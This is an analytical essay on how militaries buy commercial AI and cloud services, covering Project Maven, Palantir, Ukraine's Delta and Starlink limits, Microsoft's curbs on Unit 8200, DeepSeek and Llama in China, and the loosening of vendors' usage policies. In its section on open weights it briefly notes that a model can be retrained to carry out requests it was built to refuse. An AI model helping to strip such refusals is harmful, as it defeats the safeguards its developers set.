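In April 2015 the defense secretary set up the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in Mountain View, California, to build contacts with Silicon Valley, and the following year gave it the job of buying prototypes. Under its method, the commercial solutions opening, DIU and a military partner describe a problem in broad terms instead of writing a specification, and check that a commercial market exists. Companies usually answer with a paper of no more than five pages or a deck of no more than fifteen slides. DIU invites the promising ones to pitch, asks the best of those for full proposals and negotiates an other transaction agreement. It aims to reach an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal, and allows one to two years for the prototype.

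GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counted 450 prototype awards from 2016 through 2023, worth about $1.7 billion. The military partners paid more than 90 percent of that. Sixty-two of the awards led to production, with a combined ceiling of more than $5.5 billion. DIU aimed to make awards within 90 days, but 85 percent took longer, and the average was about 172 days.

Companies sent the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) far more proposals than it funded. DefenseScoop's *Defense Innovation Unit aims to build upon its history-making deliveries in 2022* (2023) reported 1,636 proposals and 81 new prototype agreements in fiscal year 2022, and DIU reported 1,768 proposals and 90 agreements the year after. The $204.8 million that DIU committed in 2022 was only about 2 percent of what the Pentagon spent on prototype agreements, and DIU mattered more as a model for other offices than as a buyer.

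Starting with a problem also lets vendors influence what the military asks for. DIU officials told GAO that having no fixed requirements for a project to link government and commercial communications networks let them learn from the options vendors offered. Another project, Harmonious Rook, used AI and commercial data to detect interference with satellite navigation. Its military partner said it would have struggled to assess that market and pick a vendor without DIU's knowledge of the industry. A third project, to build tools that let troops use open-source data, particularly for targeting, reached $51.3 million in obligations. Its military partner had budgeted for production before DIU took it on. In all these cases the government chose the problem and signed the agreement, so vendors influenced the request but did not control it.

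The software acquisition pathway, which the Pentagon introduced in 2020, changed how a program runs after officials decide to buy. Older rules fixed requirements years ahead, which suited ships and aircraft. Under the pathway, a program first works out what users need and writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. It then releases a basic working version and improves it in short cycles. This made frequent updates normal practice, so control over changes matters more.

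*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examined whether the pathway suits AI. Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programs, an AI tool that recommends targets and a conventional flight planner, through the planning steps and noted where official guidance explained what staff should do. The guidance clearly supported modular design and general cybersecurity, but offered weak or no support for managing training data, tracing model versions, deciding when to retrain a model and dealing with a decline in its performance. The exercise covered documents rather than real programs, whose staff may fill such gaps themselves. But a target-recommending model can get worse without any change to its code, and the guidance left each office to decide how to respond.

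### Palantir's lawsuit against the Army

Palantir, which sells software for combining and analyzing data, made progress by using an older rule, the preference for commercial products that Congress enacted in 1994. The Army planned to replace the core of its main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System, whose data architecture was over ten years old. A market study that the Army commissioned from MITRE in 2014 recommended building on commercial products. In July 2015, an Army analysis also favored a mixture of commercial and custom software, but another Army report concluded that the project "cannot be procured as a commercial product." That December, the Army invited bids to develop a new system.

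Palantir wanted to sell its existing Gotham platform, which the Marine Corps and other agencies already used. GAO, which hears complaints about federal contracts, rejected its protest in May 2016. Palantir then sued in the Court of Federal Claims and won that November (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2016). The court barred the Army from awarding the contract until it complied with the 1994 law, and the Federal Circuit upheld the order on appeal (*Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2018).

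Under that law, the Army had to use its market research to determine whether a commercial product would meet its needs as it stood, after modification, or after a reasonable change to the Army's requirements. The government argued that the trial judge had demanded a fuller investigation than the law required, but the Federal Circuit found that the Army had not made even the required determination. In its own files, the Army had rated Palantir as capable of managing the data and partly capable of combining intelligence from different sources, yet in its report it dismissed commercial products with almost no explanation. An agency does not have to put its determination in writing, but a court must be able to see the reasoning.

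The duty to consider changing the requirement gives an existing product an advantage over custom development. If Gotham met nine of the Army's ten requirements, the Army had to consider whether it needed the tenth. The government accepted in court that Congress expected commercial purchases to "reduce the need for detailed design specifications or expensive product testing." This saves money on a system that stores weather reports, but civilian sales are poor evidence that software is safe for helping to choose targets, because civilian customers don't use it for that.

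Arnold & Porter's *Palantir* (2018), a law firm's advice to its clients, said the appeal ruling "breathed new life" into the preference for commercial products. But the courts did not order the Army to buy Gotham, and the Army could still choose custom development if it first considered the alternatives properly. The courts also did not discuss what analysts might use the software for or how carefully analysts had to check its results. Companies have fewer ways to challenge an "other transaction" agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO can hear only some complaints about these agreements, and which court can hear the rest depends on how closely the agreement is tied to a later purchase.

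Gotham was also less purely commercial than its legal status suggests. Palantir told the Court of Federal Claims that it had developed the platform between 2004 and 2009 with investment from the CIA's venture capital arm. Both sides nevertheless agreed that Gotham, which Palantir also licensed to private companies, was a commercial product, and the government now had to consider buying it on commercial terms.

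### Project Maven and Google's withdrawal

While the appeal was under way, the Pentagon began its first major effort to bring commercial AI into military intelligence. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wrote in a memorandum of April 26, 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, that the department needed to "do much more, and move much faster" with AI. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The Department of Defense explained that Project Maven's first task was to detect 38 classes of objects in that video, mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. The team started with six members. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team's tools were soon in use against the Islamic State and that intelligence staff praised them.

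Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017 to supply AI tools for analyzing drone footage. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) described the deal as part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to win government customers from Amazon and Microsoft. Google called its role "nonoffensive," which SiliconANGLE (2018) explained as a promise that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The software could still label a vehicle in a video and so help someone decide to strike it.

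In April 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Around a dozen resigned. On June 1, Greene told staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (ITPro Today, *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash*). Google worked on the contract until it ended in March 2019, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find other suppliers. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

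Palantir became the project's main industry partner soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, found that Palantir held a $91.2 million contract from September 2020 to November 2022, and that Amazon and Microsoft had received at least $50 million for work on Maven. The common account that Palantir simply took over from Google is therefore incomplete. Poulson also reported in 2023 that Google had won a small contract to sell the Pentagon and the Army National Guard AI to process aerial imagery. The protest that ended Google's part in Maven therefore did not keep it out of similar work permanently.

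### Who owns the Maven Smart System

The work grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff manage targets. Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, though Toh and Mullins object that taxpayers paid for its development. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the licenses from 2022, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a license covering every Marine. *Palantir Books $480M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Prototype* (Thropp, 2024) reports that the Army's five-year, $480 million contract of 2024 still described the system as a prototype.

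The government owns or produces other parts. Breaking Defense (2024) quoted a Palantir announcement about bringing other companies' tools into a "government owned, Palantir-operated data environment." The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery for the military, took charge of producing the computer-vision models that label objects. If a license ended, the military would presumably keep its data and could run those models elsewhere. It would lose the screens, the connections between data sources and the workflows its staff had learned. Palantir is an integrator, a company that builds other firms' models into a larger system, which makes it harder to replace than the supplier of any one model.

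### The Pentagon's principles and its contracts

The Pentagon wrote its own rules for AI during the same years. Its five ethical principles of February 2020, which include the rule on defined uses and testing, call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must use appropriate judgment, remain responsible for AI's use, and take steps to limit unintended bias. They must also be able to audit a system's methods and data, and to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. In June 2022 the department added a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway to put the principles into practice.

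On paper, the Pentagon had addressed permitted use, human review, withdrawal and testing before it signed Palantir's $91.2 million contract. There is little evidence that the principles made it into contracts. The main instruction for the software pathway came out eight months after the principles, yet Lugo and Davis found that the detailed guidance on human oversight was in supplementary documents, including the 2022 strategy, and not in the plans that every program must produce. Program offices had to interpret it themselves. An other transaction depends even more on the people negotiating it, since a principle binds the company only if an official negotiates a term to that effect.

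Products did gain some features that fit the principles. The Maven Smart System, for example, lets users confirm or correct the labels that AI puts on objects. But analysts would want that feature anyway, because a system that mistakes trucks for missile launchers wastes their time. The feature is therefore weak evidence that the principles changed the design.

### A new supplier and a wider use

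Google's withdrawal did not end the use of AI to search drone video, which its employees had objected to. Commanders still wanted the capability, and other companies were willing to supply it. This counts against the strong claim that vendors determine the terms, since one company's refusal had little effect on permitted use when the Pentagon had time and other suppliers.

The software's use expanded. In 2017 it was meant to find objects in video. In later public demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user of the Maven Smart System selects a target that AI has detected, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, and orders the strike from the same screen. Palantir probably influenced this growth, though how much is unclear. In spring 2023 it published a demonstration in which an officer asked an AI assistant about enemy forces and received proposed courses of action. The demonstration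 advertised planned features before the military had settled how staff should use them. But Work had already asked for more AI, faster, in 2017, and officers had long wanted a shorter path from detection to strike, so Palantir may have shaped a change that the Pentagon already wanted.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That left far fewer people in a position to notice a mistake, though each target didn't necessarily get a hundredth of the scrutiny, because much of the saved labor was in gathering data and moving it between systems. No public rule from these years set how many people should remain.

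The Pentagon's freedom to change suppliers shrank as the platform spread. In May 2023 it published a notice justifying buying $13 million of Palantir's software without competition. It argued that rival products would need dozens, if not hundreds, of additional data connections, and so, in the words Poulson quotes, "the current competing systems do not meet the requirement." Five years earlier the Pentagon had replaced Google while Google's contract ran out, but now Palantir's past work for the military was itself the reason to keep buying from the company.

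## Commercial technology in other countries' armed forces, 2022 to 2026

The Pentagon buys most of its AI from American companies, over which American courts and officials have authority. Ukraine, Israel and Britain depend on some of the same companies but have no such authority over them, so either the vendor or Washington may limit their service. China's armed forces can use Chinese companies, which answer to the same state they do.

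### Ukraine's drones and the rules that followed them

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a new Ukrainian weapon typically spent 3 to 20 years in development and another 1 to 2 years in testing and approval, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*. Units at the front could not wait that long, so they flew civilian drones, which were cheap enough to treat more like munitions than aircraft, according to CSIS's *Across Drones, AI, and Space, Commercial Tech Is Flexing Military Muscle*. Soldiers also coordinated attacks through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were easy to use. Ukraine's government banned Telegram on state-issued devices only in September 2024, according to Kreps, warning that Russian forces could use it to track movements.

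The written rules then changed to fit what units were doing. A new system now needs only the last step of the old procedure, an operational approval that permits limited use in battle. The manufacturer submits five documents, and approval of a drone or a jammer often takes less than two weeks. The approval is valid only in wartime, and officials expect every system to go through the full procedure after the war. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* describes a parallel buying system that replaced much of the reliance on volunteers with formal channels. Units can buy directly from a list their own commander approves, and in December 2024 the government set aside $650 million for them to spend on drones over the following 11 months.

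Prior testing changed the most. A Ukrainian military commission used to check a weapon against the armed forces' requirements for it. Testers now check it against the manufacturer's technical documentation, so the company writes much of the standard that its product has to meet. The government made this change because it wanted speed, and no vendor forced it to. It had good reason to want speed, since CSIS reports that AI software for navigation and targeting raised the success rate of strikes by cheap drones from about 20 percent to as much as 70 percent.

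Ukraine has put few limits of its own on how its forces may use commercial technology. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes Brave1, a government program whose online market offers units more than 1,000 products. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of the review are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it does not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defense. Much of the decision about what to delegate therefore falls to the commanders who approve units' purchases.

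### The Delta system

Delta is the digital map on which Ukrainian forces combine reports from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces it to engineers from Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group, who began it in 2016 to help soldiers in the Donbas. NATO's standards and exercises shaped it later. Kreps's less detailed account instead calls Delta a top-down program developed under NATO sponsorship.

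Soldiers had begun to rely on Delta long before it was officially approved. Ukraine's government authorized the system on February 4, 2023, and allowed its operators to host it in a cloud outside the country, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to introduce Delta situational awareness system for military* (2023). The Defense Ministry took over development that year, and the whole defense sector had formally adopted Delta by August 2024. Denys Shmyhal, as defense minister, later signed a decree to introduce it at every level of the armed forces, though Janes, the defense publisher, said it was unclear when that would be complete.

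By then the software displayed reports and also searched video for enemy equipment. Its Avengers component detected about 12,000 items a week in 2024, by the ministry's count. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, said the AI could identify 70 percent of enemy targets within two seconds, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. Neither figure includes the rate of false detections, which a commander would need to decide how much checking to require. Checking is easier because each object on the map comes with an image and its source, and a user can contact the person who reported it, though that doesn't establish how often users do so under fire.

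Delta is evidence against the strong claim that vendors determine the terms. A ministry center writes the code and decides on updates (more than 30 in 2022), so no company can withdraw the system or impose a usage policy on it. But the data is stored on foreign servers, and many front-line users reach it through Starlink, an American company's satellite internet service.

### What happened when SpaceX limited Starlink

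SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, began supplying Starlink terminals to Ukraine shortly after Russia's invasion. The company can control where a terminal can connect and how fast it can move without losing the connection. The best-known accounts of how it used that control mix up two separate events in 2022.

The first took place in late September 2022, during the Ukrainian advance on Kherson. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in the area. At least 100 terminals went offline and drones lost their connections, according to ARISE News' summary, *Reuters: Musk Ordered Starlink Shutdown*. Reuters' sources attributed the order to fear of a Russian nuclear response, according to Zadorozhnyy's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. SpaceX disputed the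 report without identifying an error. Four months before the report, Musk had written that Starlink "will never turn off its terminals." The order is better supported than its effect on the battle, because the claim that it ruined an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav comes from one Ukrainian military official. Ukraine retook the town later that autumn.

The second event was a planned drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had secretly had coverage turned off to stop the attack, but then withdrew the claim. According to the Washington Post's correction, quoted in Mediaite's *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military’s Access*, Musk had disabled coverage near the Crimean coast before the attack began and refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk maintains that coverage had never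 been active there (DW's *Ukraine*, 2023; Snopes, 2023). In both versions he declined to allow a new use, whereas at Kherson he reportedly stopped an existing one.

In February 2023 SpaceX made this practice a general rule and took steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. Reuters' *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (2023) reports that Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said controlling drones went beyond its agreement with Ukraine and that Starlink was "never meant to be weaponized." The US Army was using Starlink at the time in experiments meant to speed up firing on targets, according to Defense One's *Decrying Starlink's 'Weaponization,' SpaceX Cuts Support for Ukrainian Military* (2023), so the limit depended on the customer as well as on the use.

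The same control later helped Ukraine. Russian units had begun mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones, so in February 2026 the Ukrainian government created a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX disconnected the rest. An adviser to Ukraine's defense minister said that Russian units had "lost all control," according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*. He had an interest in saying so, but he also admitted that Ukrainian units with unregistered terminals had lost service. SpaceX also introduced speed limits, which Ukrainian terminals avoided because they could use Starshield, the company's military service, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

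That exemption failed without warning on the night of October 13, 2026. Ukrainian drones and vehicles lost their connections above a certain speed, and troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Meduza reported that the threshold was 160 kilometers an hour on October 14, fell to between 60 and 80 the next day, and then rose again. *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reported that full service returned on October 24 and that the limits had also hampered the drones Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones.

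Accounts of who ordered the October limits conflict:

| Source of the account | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Two US officials and a Western official, speaking to Reuters | Someone in the White House, whose message reached Pentagon leaders |
| A senior US official | Not the president, who made "no such request" |
| People familiar with the matter, speaking to CBS News | Musk |
| Musk, in mid-October | The US military or the president, because the government owns and controls Starshield |
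| Musk, around October 24 | SpaceX, which "simply enforced our terms" |

The timing fits the Reuters account that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026), because Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian refineries. A senior Ukrainian official also said that Kyiv had been told it was a White House decision. The competing account, that Musk chose to restrict access (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, CBS News), gained support when Musk changed his explanation. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports that he said SpaceX had closed a gap that Ukrainian troops used for drone strikes. Musk's admission is the strongest evidence available that SpaceX made its own decision, but it does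 not rule out a White House request, since a company may act on a government's request and also believe that its terms justify the action.

The result for Ukraine was the same. Commanders lost a use they wanted because of a decision made in another country, and no equivalent service was ready. Kherson in 2022 and the October limits are closer to the evidence that the strong claim requires than anything in the American record before 2024. They concern a communications service rather than an AI model, but any AI tool that runs on a vendor's computers has the same weakness. By December, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) reported a search for alternatives well beyond Ukraine.

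### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Israel's military develops important targeting tools itself, including Gospel, which recommends targets. It also rents storage, translation and AI services from American cloud companies. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that in March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times what it had been just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Because the military rented these services, the companies had some power over how it used them, but only if they knew what it was using them for.

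Microsoft knew little about how the Israeli military used its products. In May 2025 it said a review had found no evidence that the military had used them to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in The Guardian's *'A million calls an hour'* that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told them that the recordings had helped to prepare airstrikes.

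Microsoft opened a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote on September 25, 2025 that the company had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the customer's content. The records supported parts of the newspaper's account, namely the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A cloud company can therefore see how much data a customer stores, where it is stored, and which services the customer pays for, without knowing whether the files contain payroll records or intercepted calls. Smith thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its privacy commitments.

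Microsoft then disabled some of one unit's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, saying that it does not supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It continued to provide its cybersecurity services and to do other work for the Israeli military. Davies and Abraham reported that the unit had already moved the data out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

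A vendor thus enforced its own rule on permitted use against a military customer in wartime. It stopped the use of its servers, but there is no sign that it stopped the surveillance. The unit had several weeks' warning and could copy its files to another provider, much as the Pentagon had time to replace Google on Project Maven.

Israel had already tried to prevent such a refusal in Nimbus, a cloud contract its government signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. According to a Guardian investigation by Davies and Abraham, the contract forbids both companies to suspend Israel's access or restrict its use of their products, even if that use breaks their ordinary terms of service. Israeli officials had feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw. A customer that expects a vendor might refuse service can therefore negotiate terms that forbid it before signing. The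 Pentagon and an American AI company also disagreed over a vendor's right to refuse in 2026.

### Britain's faster buying and its safeguards

Britain has had no public dispute of this kind, so the evidence there comes from its procurement rules. In February 2024 the Ministry of Defence adopted an Integrated Procurement Model that allows at most five years for an equipment program and three for a digital one. By default, programs deliver a "minimum deployable capability quickly" and then improve it. The model also brings companies in earlier. Even three years is slow by the standards of Palantir and Anduril, which had told a parliamentary committee that they measured product timelines in weeks or months.

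Several safeguards remain in this faster process. Experts have to challenge a program's assumptions at the start, when changing course is cheapest. A directive from November 2024, JSP 936, requires safe and responsible practices in every defense project that includes AI, and each military command has named a senior officer to ensure it has processes for following them. In November 2025 the ministry began a trial of its AI Model Arena. The platform, built with the British company Advai, tests models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

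The Arena matters most for this question because it lets the buyer check a vendor's claims with tests the vendor did not write. Ukraine's wartime procedure instead starts from the manufacturer's documents. But the Arena was only a pilot, and Goussac and Boulanin warn that certification methods designed for fixed products are poorly suited to AI sold as a continually updated service.

They also found that the procurement model does not explain how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI apply to a purchase. An official buying a targeting tool must follow both the procurement model and JSP 936, and work out how they fit together. A separate legal duty to review new weapons also applies. On paper, Britain has made its own officials responsible for prior testing and, in part, for human review. The safeguards that Goussac and Boulanin describe do much less to give the ministry the power to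 change or withdraw a tool, so it would have to secure that power in each contract.

### Chinese military use of DeepSeek and Qwen

The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The Chinese army has taken an interest in both. Reuters examined procurement records, patents and research papers for *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) and found a dozen tenders from army entities that year that referred to DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would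 take human planners 48 hours.

This evidence shows more about what the army wants than about what it has. A tender is only a request, Norinco was advertising a product, and the university's speed comparison doesn't show whether the assessments were good. Much military procurement never becomes public. DeepSeek's lead in the tenders may also reflect its sudden fame in early 2025, when officials across China were eager to mention it.

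The companies' own rules appear to have had little effect. The license for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, prohibited military use "in any way." A month later the company released its R1 model under the MIT license, a standard open-source license that does not restrict military use. There is no public record of DeepSeek trying to enforce the earlier ban against the army. It would have struggled to do so, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work and the Communist Party controls both the courts and the army.

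The state is therefore the only body in China able to set firm limits on permitted use, but it has published few. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover conventional targeting and planning, where the army would be most likely to use a language model. Little is known outside the army about how much Chinese officers review a model's output. Vendors clearly lack control over military use, but it does not follow that the state exercises careful control instead.

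### Where supplier power comes from

The cases differ most in whether the supplier could stop the service and whether the user could replace it.

| Product and user | Could the supplier stop it remotely? | Could the user replace it? | Who had the final say on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, Ukraine | Yes, by area and speed | Not quickly | SpaceX, the US government or both |
| Delta, Ukraine | No outside vendor, though it depends on foreign servers and Starlink | The state owns it | Ukraine's Defense Ministry |
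| Azure, Israel's Unit 8200 | Yes, by subscription | Yes, with another cloud | Microsoft, on its own servers only |
| Google and Amazon clouds, Israel | Technically yes, but the contract reportedly forbids it | Not tested | The Israeli government |
| Downloaded DeepSeek and Qwen models, China | No | Yes, with other open models | The Chinese state |

A supplier must be able to control its service remotely to have this kind of power, but that ability does not guarantee it. Microsoft and SpaceX could both turn off a service, but Unit 8200 only had to store its files elsewhere, while Ukraine needed Starlink, a satellite network that nobody else could supply at that scale. AI models are like cloud storage when several vendors offer similar ones, but they become more like Starlink as a military builds its procedures around a single system.

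Home-country law can strengthen a supplier's bargaining position or take away its choice about whether to supply a customer. If the Reuters account of October 2026 is right, the White House used SpaceX's control of the network as leverage. Either the company or its government can then refuse a foreign customer, who may not learn which of them did. In China the supplier and the army have the same government, so the vendor can't obstruct the army by refusing, but this also removes an outside check.

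Releasing a model's weights weakens the vendor's control over how it is used, including in other countries. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's policy banned military use, and the company called the army's use unauthorized. But a user with the weights can retrain a model to carry out requests it was built to refuse, and Meta could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computers, so its remaining option was to go to court in China.

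For a country like Ukraine or Britain, the same property protects against a supplier's change of mind, but the military has to provide the computers, fix faults and decide when to move to a newer version. It cannot count on the developer for support. It also inherits choices the developer made in training, such as which sources the model learned from and which errors were acceptable. The military can change some of these by retraining the model, but only if its own tests find them first.

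## AI companies' defense contracts and the new buying rules, January 2024 to January 2026

Unlike DeepSeek's open-weight models, most leading American models run only on computers operated by the maker or a cloud company, so the makers' usage rules mattered more to the Pentagon than DeepSeek's license did to the Chinese army. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's and Meta's rules banned military work, and Google had promised after the protest over Project Maven not to build AI for weapons. Eighteen months later, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI had all agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write contracts that allow any lawful use of the AI they buy.

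### How the companies opened their models to the military

OpenAI changed its usage policy on January 10, 2024, without announcing it. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had wanted a clearer document (*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, 2024). In a later email, the spokesperson said OpenAI planned to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA and wanted a policy that allowed it to discuss such work.

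OpenAI's old policy apparently barred an army clerk from processing purchase orders with ChatGPT. The new policy allowed that, but it left unclear whether a planner could ask for a ranked list of targets, and OpenAI declined to say whether its rule against causing harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the narrower wording left room to support military operations as long as nobody used the model to develop weapons. The old ban may not have restrained anyone much, since OpenAI declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

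Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into contracts with particular customers. In June 2024 it said that selected agencies could use its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence, for example to get early warning of military activity. The exceptions covered only models at the second level of the company's risk scale. That November Anthropic began offering Claude to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Anthropic and Meta relied on established contractors to handle the government's security and procurement requirements.

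Meta announced its own exception the same month. Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the contractors that would bring Llama to government agencies (*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, 2024). Another contractor, Scale AI, was adapting the model to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg argued that American security would benefit if American open models became the world's standard, and that governments were responsible for using them lawfully and ethically. Meta did not change its public policy, which still forbids a foreign army to use Llama for war even though Lockheed Martin builds on the model with Meta's permission. Deccan Herald called the move an exception to the policy.

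On February 4, 2025, Google deleted a section of its AI principles headed "AI applications we will not pursue" (Bicheno, 2025). Google wrote in a blog post about the revised principles that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Google's chief executive had attended President Donald Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier, though the timing doesn't establish a motive.

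The decisive wording comes from the companies' policies and announcements. Google's comes from quotations in The Intercept and in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), and Meta's comes from its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*.

| Company and date of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use "to harm yourself or others," with "develop or use weapons" as an example |
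| Anthropic, June 2024 | General policy, with no published exceptions for government | "Legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" allowed for selected agencies; ban on "the design or use of weapons" kept |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same text, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |

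Nobody has produced evidence that the government ordered any of these changes. The companies controlled the first term of delegation, which is what uses are permitted, and loosened it themselves when they wanted government customers or expected to want them. This weakens the strong claim that vendors determine the terms, because when a company rewrites its rules to suit a customer, the customer's wishes shape the rules even though the company writes them. Anthropic's approach kept more control with the vendor. Under the March 2026 wording of *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), the company may adapt its limits to a government customer's mission only if the remaining safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment."

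### The July 2025 awards

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would help it develop AI agents. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported a ceiling of $200 million for each company. The Pentagon did not specify the missions. A month earlier, when the Pentagon announced OpenAI's share, an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the agents would resemble virtual assistants and take over mundane tasks.

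The contract ceilings are a poor guide to what the Pentagon spent. It committed $1.9 million to OpenAI at the start, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. A later entry in the contract database HigherGov lists the agreement's potential value as $1,999,999, even after an extension to June 2027, though the entry may leave out money from other amendments. Unlike the suppliers of integrated circuits in 1962, OpenAI had enough civilian sales to turn down military money on this scale.

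All four awards were other transaction agreements, which, as Poulson notes, are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website. This makes them hard to examine from outside, and journalists had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the text. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) is based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

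The released pages describe work beyond mundane tasks. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making," for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and warfighting. The Pentagon could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading, and comment on the department's AI strategy. Under its agreement, Google would "inform" that strategy, lead seminars on responsible AI and report on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

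These clauses give vendors a formal way to influence what the military asks for, much as the Defense Innovation Unit's open-ended problem statements did. Officials still decide, and the released text doesn't show whether they took any of the advice. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the companies were much more closely involved in the Pentagon's AI development than outsiders had understood.

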